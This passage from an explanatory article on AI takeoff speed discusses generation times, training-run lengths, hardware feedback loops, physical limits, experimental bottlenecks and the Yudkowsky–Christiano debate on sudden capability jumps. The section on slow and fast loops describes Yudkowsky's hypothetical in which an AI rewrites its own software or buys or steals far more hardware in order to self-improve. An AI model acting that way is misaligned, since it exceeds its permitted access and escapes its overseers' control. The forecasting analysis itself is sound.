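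Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003) shows more generally that a quantity x growing at a rate of x^p reaches infinity in finite time for any exponent p above 1, although the time increases from 10 to 100 units as p falls from 1.1 to 1.01. The programmer Hal Finney, quoted in the mailing-list message *Re: Hans Moravec*, doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the difficulty of coordinating more and more computers. Later models represent these effects with β and λ, but they mostly still use continuous equations.

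### Improvement in discrete turns

Real feedback has a delay, whereas in a continuous equation each tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker it is connected to. The volume jumps each time the sound crosses the gap, which takes only about a tenth of a second, so a continuous equation describes the result well enough. But an AI company may have to wait months before a better model can help to build the next one.

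Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. If it is fixed, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, because only finitely many turns can occur and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. Suppose capability A starts at 1, each turn takes three months, and each turn adds A² to A. After a year A is 1,806, and after 18 months it is about 10 trillion. In the corresponding continuous equation, A reaches infinity after three months.

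Capability can therefore become infinite only if the turns shorten fast enough. The table shows how long various numbers of turns would take if the first took three months.

| Length of later turns | 10 turns | 1,000 turns | Infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always three months | 2.5 years | 250 years | Never |
| The nth takes 3/n months | 8.8 months | 22 months | Never |
| Each takes half as long as the last | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
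| The same, but never less than a week | 7 months | 20 years | Never |

Ord proves that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for singular growth, meaning growth that reaches infinity on a finite date. If Tₙ is the length of the nth turn and ΔAₙ is the capability it adds, they are:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition because it lets infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. The second is the boundlessness condition. Exceeding one by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other.

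A loop can improve AI extremely fast and still fail the Zeno condition. Suppose the nth turn takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a 620-digit number in just over two months, but it never becomes infinite. Suppose instead that the nth turn takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 months, and adds only 1/n to A. This loop meets both conditions, so A reaches infinity after about eight years and five months. Halfway to that date, however, each turn would have to take less than 10⁻²³ seconds.

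Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each turn achieves. If the gains per turn rise quickly enough, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays at three months. Falling doubling times are therefore evidence of acceleration, but not of singular growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. For example, a measure that grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the third and so on would rise about 310-fold in a year, but it would stay finite at every later date if the pattern continued. The equation behind the 17-month example of accelerating software progress can reach infinity because it has no generation time.

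These results also mean that estimates of the returns to research, which cover only a limited period, cannot settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens at every later level of capability. Ord still counts increasing returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also want to know how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

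### How long the real loops take

AI can contribute to its own development through several feedback loops. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improvements to pretraining take months to have an effect. Designing a successor to the most advanced method of printing chips, which is Ord's example of a slow loop, takes decades. The shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but Ord expects them to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

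Training a new model is therefore the loop that matters most for a software intelligence explosion. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, likewise estimates that training a leading model takes about three months.

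Training runs have been getting longer, whereas singular growth requires them to get shorter. Based on 38 leading language models, Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs have been a convenient way to use more computation, and they account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018.

There is a limit to how long a run is worth continuing, because a developer who starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Suppose these improve at a continuous rate g and the model has to be ready by a fixed date. A run of length D then provides useful computation in proportion to:

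D × e^(−gD)

This is greatest when D = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power. Together they make g about 1.4 a year, so the best length is 8.6 months. On present trends, leading developers would reach that 8.6-month limit in about 2027.

The same formula is a reason to expect shorter training runs during a takeoff. If algorithms improved ten times as fast and chips stopped improving, the best length would fall to about 33 days. A developer that trained for longer would end up with a model based on badly outdated methods. But *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* argues that past run lengths, though consistent with most of the formula's upper limits, do not support its account of how developers decide how long to train. Developers might not shorten their runs as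 promptly as the formula implies they should.

The final training run is also only part of each cycle. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) describe it as the last step, after developers have run experiments at various scales, generated artificial training data and trained models they never release. Suppose this earlier work takes 12 months and the final run takes three. If AI makes the earlier work ten times as fast but the final run still takes three months, the cycle shortens from 15 months to 4.2. If the final run becomes instantaneous but the earlier work does not speed up, the cycle still takes 12 months.

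Developers can work on the next model while the current one trains, which saves time. Staggering several training runs would also produce new models more often. But a model that is still in training cannot help design its successor, and runs that share a fixed stock of chips each take longer.

### Shorter runs and improvements after training

More efficient training lets a developer train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in less. A run that needs a tenth as much computation can finish in nine days instead of 90, if the developer can still use all its chips effectively. The computation needed to reach GPT-2's loss was measured to fall about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace, a tenfold saving takes two and a half years, and at ten times that pace it takes three months.

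Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. The saving was 45-fold for predicting the text of research papers, 48-fold for private code and 127-fold for mathematical reasoning. On the same chips, a 50-fold saving would shorten a 90-day training run to less than two days. But Magic then used ten times as much computation to train a model that outperformed every open base model at predicting text. Developers who compete on capability have an obvious reason to use efficiency gains to train stronger models rather than to finish sooner.

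Very small models already train quickly. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* (Blanco, 2026) describes a version of the speedrun for AI agents that uses a model with 124 million weights. The record training time is under 90 seconds on eight H100s, fast enough for about 960 complete runs a day. Agents can use these runs to test ideas, but they do not become more capable until somebody applies the ideas to a model of their own size.

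Forethought calculates how much retraining would slow an accelerating takeoff. Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before software progress becomes twice as fast. With retraining, the whole cycle becomes twice as fast only if training also takes half as long. The developer can do this by using one more doubling of efficiency to shorten the training run instead of improving the model. Progress then doubles in speed after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

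The delay from retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be rapid. If one doubling of software were enough to double the speed of progress, retraining would raise the requirement to two doublings. In the 17-month example, retraining would raise the requirement from about 2.6 doublings to 3.6, and reaching ten times today's pace would take about 23 months.

This calculation assumes that developers shorten their training runs gradually as AI takes over more of the research. Forethought also modelled a more sudden change, in which training runs still take 100 days when AI fully automates the research. By that point in the model, software is improving about ten times as fast as it does today. The table shows how long software efficiency takes to become infinite in that model, and in a version where runs initially take 30 days.

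| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than ten months unless training runs have already become much shorter or developers can make large improvements without retraining. Even ten months may be too short an estimate, because the model treats retraining as continuous. Half of the available computation constantly adds to the AI's training, and every gain immediately helps with further research. Software can therefore reach infinity in finite time in the model, which Ord's theorem rules out if each new AI takes even a day to train.

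Improvements after pretraining could avoid some of the wait. Reinforcement learning made o3 far more capable than GPT-4o despite a similar pretraining loss. Better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways of running an existing model can also help. These gains would continue even if pretraining stopped. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and give them time to find better training methods.

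However, each cycle of reinforcement learning also takes time. A model can practise a short coding task many times in an hour, but a single attempt at a research project that takes people three months would take the model days, no matter how many chips the developer had. If models can learn some skills only from long projects, the reinforcement learning cycle will also have a minimum length.

### From acceleration to a plateau

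Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could reduce generation times to almost nothing, and describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold if generation times have some minimum. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach the minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Finally, capability approaches a limit and levels off.

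Suppose each improvement cycle doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each later cycle takes 10% less time than the previous one. If this continued forever, capability would become infinite after ten years. If no cycle can take less than a month, acceleration stops after 24 cycles, a little over nine years from the start. Capability then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, until something else slows it down. The accelerating curve would fit the first nine years, but extrapolating it would wrongly predict infinite capability by the end of the tenth.

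This sequence assumes that each turn multiplies capability by the same factor. If the gains per turn kept growing, progress could continue to accelerate after the generation time reached its minimum, though capability would not become infinite in finite time. If each turn added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the generation time reached that minimum.

Improvement could plateau at almost any level. Even perfect reasoning would not remove the need for experiments or make chaotic systems predictable, and an explosion might stop long before AI reasons perfectly. Neural networks may be inherently less efficient than some other design, silicon chips have limits, and the available training data may lack what an AI needs to learn certain skills. Different starting systems could therefore plateau at different levels.

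### Measures that reach infinity

Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating can depend on how researchers measure it. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Singular growth, in which a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, would show up on either scale, because the quantity's logarithm goes to infinity on the same date.

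Some measures can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose an AI system does tasks that take an hour each. If it fails at one in 100, it works for an average of 100 hours between failures. If it fails at one in 10,000, the average is 10,000 hours, and if it never fails, the average is infinite. Yet its success rate has risen only from 99% to 100%. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an early mathematical description contained an infinity that physicists later traced to their choice of coordinates.

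METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind. A model with an infinite time horizon could reliably complete the sort of computer task in METR's tests, however long the task was. But it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack originality, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computation. Efficiency has a similar weakness, because even with unlimited computation, today's training methods might not produce a system that excels at work whose quality no computer can check.

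### A fast takeoff without infinity

Takeoff could be too fast for people to manage even without singular growth. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year. Ord considers this enough to create many of the dangers of an intelligence explosion. This speedup would require a large workforce of capable AI researchers and enough experiments for them to work on, but not ever-shorter improvement cycles or increasing returns.

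The time it takes to build each generation limits how much of a takeoff can come from AI systems building their own successors. If each generation takes three months, four fit into a year, but none can be completed in six weeks. Unless developers had first cut training to a few days, "years of progress in weeks" would have to come from improvements to existing models, the work of many copies, or the single large step to the next model.

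Long improvement cycles do not necessarily make a takeoff safer, because more progress accumulates between one model and the next. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a model released three months after its predecessor would be ahead of it by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A company three months behind the leader would be behind by the same amount.

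## Slower processes: chips, factories and physical experiments

A software intelligence explosion would have to run on a fixed stock of chips. Over a longer period the stock can grow, and AI could help by designing better chips or building more of them. Both take longer than training a model because they involve making physical things, but they could keep AI progress going after the easier software improvements had run out.

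### Two loops through hardware

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a chip technology loop, in which AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which manufactures them) and ASML (which makes the machines that print them). Better chips can run more AI researchers, which design still better chips. In the chip production loop, robots also take over the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

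| | Software | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | AI research | Research and design at chip companies | All the labour of building and running chip factories |
| Lead time | About three months to train a new model | Months to adapt factories, then many months to make enough chips | Years to build new factories |
| What could shorten it | Improving existing models instead of training new ones | Designs that factories can make without refitting | Faster ways of building factories |
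| Chance that the loop alone accelerates | About 50% | About 65% | About 80% |

In Forethought's rough judgement, the slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of total resources for hardware research produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar. Those resources included equipment as well as people, so extra thinking alone would achieve less, but progress would accelerate as long as each doubling of thinking produced more than one doubling of computing power per dollar. For chip production, Forethought argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so growth would accelerate if the robots also got better. Raw materials could become scarce, though innovation has more than made up for this in the past. Forethought's percentages don't account for regulation or war.

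A better chip design can increase the supply of computation without any new factories. Suppose the world's AI chips represent two years of factory output. If the same factories switched to a chip that was ten times as powerful, they would match the computing power of all the existing chips after about ten weeks of production. Most of the delay would come from developing the chip and preparing the factories to make it.

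Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than AI research. Experienced engineers outside the AI companies pass much of the knowledge on to their apprentices, so AI developers have less data to train on. The work is also more varied, and testing a new manufacturing process requires physically making something. Chip production would probably be automated last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

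### Weak loops that reinforce each other

Software and hardware research could accelerate together even if neither would alone. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and each doubling of total research so far doubles software efficiency 0.7 times and chip performance 0.5 times. Both values of r are below 1, so progress in either field alone would slow. But the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, so it doubles 1.2 times. Progress would therefore accelerate, ignoring the time it takes to make the chips.

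*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the whole economy. In its model, advances in one field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it reaches infinity in a finite time, if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Put another way, a dollar spent on running AI must eventually produce more than a dollar of output.

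In their numerical illustration, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and growth becomes infinite within six years. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a shorter article on the same model, calculates that automating 13% of tasks would be enough if the share were the same in every sector. Automating 8% would double economic growth. Automating a task in hardware research counts for several times as much as automating one in the production of final goods, because hardware has had unusually high returns to research.

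These thresholds are low partly because the model assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is exactly 1, so the tasks left to people never cap output. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important in reality. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but this is much harder than automating 13% of tasks once.

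Crossing the threshold may also have little effect for a long time, because output could take many decades to approach infinity if the feedback is barely strong enough. The model is more useful for showing that weak feedback loops combine than for predicting when growth would take off.

### How far each loop could go

Even a strong loop eventually reaches physical limits. In a rough research note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate how much each loop could increase effective compute (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency).

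| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹³-fold | AI can learn far more efficiently than the human brain |
| Chip technology | About 200-fold with current types of chip, 10⁶-fold in total | Chips approach the minimum energy for ordinary computation |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10⁵-fold | Solar power multiplies the world's energy supply by 3,000 |
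| Chip production in space | A further 10⁹-fold | Solar collectors capture all the sun's energy |

The software estimate uses a similar method to Davidson and Houlden's, but assumes that the first AI system to match top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train instead of 10²⁸. A person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by adulthood, so training could become 100,000 times more efficient before AI learns as efficiently as people do. AI could probably surpass the brain's efficiency, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains out of living cells. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill allow another factor of 10⁴ to 10¹² for such reasons, which gives a total gain of 10⁹ to 10¹⁷, with 10¹³ in the middle.

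The figure of 10²⁹ is an extrapolation that assumes training compute grows by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If 10²⁶ operations were enough to match top experts, training would be only 100 times less efficient than human learning, and the same method would give a total of 10¹⁰ instead of 10¹³. That would still be an enormous improvement, but developers would have used up more of the possible gains before the explosion began.

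Physics limits how energy-efficient chips can become. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. At roughly ten erasures per operation, a chip operating at this limit would perform 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. The limit applies only to operations that erase information, so computers that avoided erasure could in principle do better.

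Energy limits chip production. AI chips use between 0.1% and 0.3% of the world's electricity. If that share rose 100-fold and the total energy supply grew 3,000-fold, there would be enough energy for 300,000 times as much computation with chips of the same efficiency. These are limits on what is physically possible, and Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill set aside whether people would want to cover so much of the Earth with solar panels.

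The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would take about 21 years to grow 10¹¹-fold, the combined limit for advances in chip technology and increased production on Earth. But nobody knows whether the pace could continue that long, and a takeoff might slow down well before the limit.

### Kelly's objection to "thinkism"

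Research needs other physical things besides chips. *Thinkism*, a late 2008 essay in The Technium by Kevin Kelly, founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues against the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thinking about it. Kelly was criticizing a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out within hours how to design artificial proteins, orders them from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology a few days later.

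Kelly accepted the idea of machines more intelligent than people and expected them to speed up science. But he argued that without experiments and prototypes, "an intelligence can have thoughts but not results". Such machines could not work out how cells age by reading everything written about cells, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet and can be collected only as fast as a cell's metabolism allows. Physicists a thousand times as clever as today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations can run quickly, but researchers have to check them against real cells, which work more slowly.

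*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that existing data may contain more than people have noticed. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make hot-air balloons, but apparently never thought of making them. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. In one study, half of the participants recognised Napoleon from a portrait of 42 pixels, which suggests that a mind suited to a problem can solve it with surprisingly little information.

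The reply also lists four ways to speed up the experiments themselves: make each one faster, get more information from it, run many at once, or choose better ones. Laboratories already use robots to test large numbers of chemicals at the same time. A superintelligence might learn from ten experiments what people would learn from a thousand. It might also choose an easier problem, such as repairing the damage that ageing does to cells without fully understanding how cells work.

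Better choices of experiment and parallel testing could reduce the number of rounds a project needs, but they usually don't shorten each round. If a project needs 20 rounds of month-long tests on cells, it takes at least 20 months. Researchers might cut that to four rounds, but the project would still take at least four months, even if the thinking took no time. A test of whether a drug makes mice live longer takes as long as the mice live, usually two or three years. Researchers could look for an early sign that predicts lifespan, but they would need at least one full-length experiment to find out whether it was reliable.

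*Think Twice* offers no evidence that good judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed a hundredfold. Jaffe and Sherburn measured something similar in AI research, and found that the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental compute as the best model. The reply subjectively estimates that innovation ran three or four times as fast during the Second World War, when governments put far more money and people into research. A speed-up of that size would be important, but it would not reduce years of work to weeks.

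AI has since made great progress on part of the problem in Kelly's scenario. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, contributed to a Nobel Prize. Yet Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that drug discovery has not accelerated nearly as much as mathematics.

### Why some fields would speed up more than others

Benjamin Jones turns this disagreement into something researchers could measure. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, a laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between people and machines. With fairly strong bottlenecks (σ = 0.5), the equation for its rate of progress simplifies to:

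speed-up = 1/(α/√m + 1 − α)²

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and m is the amount of work a dollar buys from AI divided by the amount it buys from a person.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI 10 times as cost-effective as people | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.6 times as fast | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 60% | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |

The first row could describe a field with a lot of laboratory work. Once AI is 100 times as cost-effective as people in that field, making it infinitely better adds almost nothing, but doubling the share of tasks it can do makes progress about two and a half times as fast. A robot that could reliably handle laboratory animals might therefore do more for medicine than a much more intelligent model. In the last row, which is more like software, better AI still makes a large difference.

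Jones also derives a rule for small improvements. If machines account for 10% of a laboratory's spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up research by about 0.1%. As AI gets better at its share of the tasks, the laboratory spends more of its money on the people who do the rest, so further improvements to AI speed up research less. In the 30% example, a laboratory would spend only about 4% of its budget on AI once AI was 100 times as cost-effective as people.

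Jones later co-led the study in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how AI could speed up different fields. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, AI's current abilities would roughly double research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every non-physical step, output would increase at most 15- or 16-fold. These scenarios depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Researchers barely used Claude for the 20% of tasks at which AI is least capable, which includes most physical work.

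### More ideas than laboratories can test

Some scientists already report that AI helps them produce hypotheses faster than they can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists. They estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as collecting data or doing physical experiments.

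Seven hours is about a sixth of a 40-hour week. A scientist who spent all seven hours on similar work could do about a fifth more of it, provided that nothing else held up the research. However, Hall quotes Codreanu as saying that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

The survey relies on what scientists remember and believe, and it recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A growing backlog also does not mean that discovery has slowed, because a laboratory that can pick out the best 50 of 500 ideas may learn more from testing them than one that has only 50 ideas and tests them all. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) gives the example of Google's Co-Scientist, in which AI agents debate and rank biomedical hypotheses, though human experts still decided which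 ones to test in the laboratory.

Automating the laboratory would relieve the bottleneck more directly. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. For now, scientists use AI mainly at their desks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages.

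### AI capabilities and the wider economy

Slow experiments in biology would slow a takeoff in the wider economy, which depends on hospitals, farms, building sites and power stations as well as computers. They would not necessarily slow a takeoff in AI capabilities, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers. Christiano's doubling test uses world output, so it detects only an economic takeoff.

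An economy can grow slowly even when part of it becomes extremely productive. Suppose people spend half their income on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, and half on care and housing, whose costs do not change. If they keep buying the two in the same proportions, what used to cost $100 now costs $55, so they can afford only 1.8 times as much. Care and housing now take up 91% of their spending, so making the other things even cheaper would barely help. Economists call this the Baumol effect. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites research on American data that found uneven innovation across industries has slowed overall productivity growth in this way.

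AI and robots that could also provide care and build houses would remove this limit. Until then, AI capabilities could be far ahead of their economic effects, especially if regulators or customers were slow to accept AI's inventions.

The two kinds of takeoff could also happen together. In one of Forethought's scenarios, neither better software nor better chip design is enough to make progress accelerate. AI improves at about its 2020 to 2024 pace at first, then speeds up as robots build more factories, which make more chips. In another, software improves rapidly but slows after roughly a thousandfold gain, and further progress waits for hardware. The world would then have much more capable AI for some time before it had the factories to match.

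## Whether capabilities could jump suddenly

Feedback loops speed up progress over many cycles, but capabilities could also rise in a single step if AI crossed a threshold beyond which existing methods suddenly worked far better. Yudkowsky has defended this possibility since his 2008 debate with Hanson, and he and Christiano argued about it at length in September 2021.

### Chimpanzees and humans

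Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never built anything like a nuclear power station. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, chimpanzees have roughly four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans have roughly four times as many as chimpanzees. The first increase changed little, but language, mathematics and spacecraft followed the second.

Yudkowsky argues that because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, a fairly small change in design must have been enough to turn a mind suited to a chimpanzee's problems into one that could learn almost anything. Our ancestors evolved to chip handaxes and outwit each other, but the same kind of brain can also design reactors. If a small change could do that for brains, AI developers might come across a similar one.

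The change was also quick. Humans and chimpanzees have evolved separately for about seven million years, or 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* makes this comparison but calls it forced.

Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so it could go millions of years without making simple improvements that did little for an animal's survival. The same article compares this to a company that makes good products but forgets to hire a sales department. Its sales jump suddenly when it hires one, but few companies would make that mistake. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements early, while the systems are still weak.

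Yudkowsky accepts that this difference should change the shape of the curve but denies that it makes the curve smooth. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that simple changes that made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture almost certainly existed, so the question is whether AI developers would overlook the equivalent. Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that everything a generation of animals has learned is lost when it dies, so humans could gain enormously by starting to pass their knowledge on. AI systems already train on that knowledge, so they cannot make the same gain again.

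The human case is good evidence that a modest change can have huge effects, but much weaker evidence that thousands of well-funded researchers would miss such a change for years and then find it all at once.

### The chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky illustrates a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. If k is 0.999, a single neutron starts a chain that averages 1,000 neutrons in total and then dies out. If k is 1.001, the chain reaction can grow without limit. Yudkowsky says he does not intend an argument by analogy, but he uses the same numbers to dispute Christiano's claim that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thinks the mediocre version might come only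 a month or even an hour earlier.

But crossing the threshold makes little difference at first. After 100 turns, the number of neutrons has fallen by about 10% if k is 0.999 and risen by about 10% if k is 1.001. After 10,000 turns, it has fallen or risen by a factor of about 22,000. If each turn took three months, as training a leading AI model does, 100 turns would take 25 years. If each took an hour, 10,000 turns would take 14 months.

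The reactor also had a second threshold, which is a better case for a sudden takeoff. About 0.6% of its neutrons came out after a delay. With k at 1.0006, the reaction needed these delayed neutrons to sustain itself, and it doubled every two minutes. If the other neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Raising k by 0.6% would therefore have made the reaction about 1,200 times as fast.

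AI research has slow and fast loops too. An AI system might improve steadily through new training runs, then become good enough to keep improving through quick changes alone. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, it does this by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing access to far more hardware, without waiting for new chip factories. The takeoff would then speed up abruptly. This requires the quick changes to keep producing gains, but Ord expects improvements that leave the underlying model unchanged to run out soon.

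Christiano replies that quick loops should also improve gradually. If one system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month and would have done so first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* also questions the nuclear comparison, because nothing in AI research corresponds to escaping neutrons. Algorithms aren't lost once discovered, so any AI that keeps making discoveries is in a sense "critical". Takeoff speed then depends on whether each discovery takes more or less time than the last.

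Yudkowsky attributes a third position to Hanson, while noting that Hanson has not confirmed it. On this view, the world economy already reinvests its discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially for decades. A single AI system would contribute very little compared with billions of people. Growth would rise gradually as AI became cheaper and did more of the world's thinking. This is plausible for the whole economy, but less so for AI research, where a few companies with a few thousand researchers each do much of the work.

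### A missing insight

The third argument is that AI may lack one important idea. Before the Wright brothers flew, nobody had an aeroplane that flew 80% as fast. Yudkowsky reasons that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might likewise have far less than 95% of the effect. He also cites Bitcoin, because a year before it appeared, no cryptocurrency with most of the same ideas had handled a tenth as many transactions.

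Christiano's main argument against sudden jumps is that if many people want something, and a slightly worse version is easier to make and almost as good, somebody will make that version first. A single AI project may well fail until someone suggests the right technique, but he doubts that this happens to the best projects in a competitive field, because they have already tried the easy improvements. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he uses this argument to explain the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Very little money had gone into computer Go before, so a large laboratory could advance quickly.

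However, a field can attract a lot of money and still neglect the approach that works. Companies were spending billions on software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, and the world spent far more on transport than the Wright brothers did. Christiano's rule therefore depends on how one draws the boundaries of the field, which makes it hard to apply in advance. In another conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger also objects that whether a much better algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world, which the modest effects of most past inventions do not change. Those effects can still help to estimate how likely such an algorithm is, if AI resembles other technologies.

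Hanson argues that great changes are the sum of many inventions, each making the next possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. The history of language models fits this only partly, because the Transformer alone accounts for much of the measured gain in efficiency. But even a large insight does not have to cause a jump. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so much of its benefit arrived gradually as developers bought more chips.

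### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to the strength of chess programs. The researchers extended each trend's past rate of progress to predict the next point, and measured a jump by how many years ahead of that prediction the progress came. For example, if a measure had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They also judged whether each earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to be a clear departure from it.

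| Size of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| 100 years or more, and a clear departure | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last row. The researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are more like an upper limit than an average for technology. On average, large and clear jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend.

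*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one crossed non-stop in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in 1957, because an unpowered missile can cover that distance only if it is travelling extremely fast. Someone following the speed and range of rockets could have predicted this. An AI system might likewise improve steadily for years, then take over a job once it became reliable enough to work alone.

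Nuclear weapons made the largest jump relevant to this debate. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice as powerful as TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, which put them roughly 7,000 years ahead of the trend, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. AI Impacts found more jumps in single features of products, such as the size of ships, than in other measures. This gives some support to Christiano, who expects smooth progress in what people are trying to improve.

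Neither of the two AI trends in the survey, chess ratings and image recognition accuracy, contained a jump equal to ten or more years of progress. But the image data covered only two years before the breakthrough being assessed, and ten years is a high threshold in such a fast-moving field. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a sudden 1,000-fold gain equals about seven and a half years of progress, which is below the threshold.

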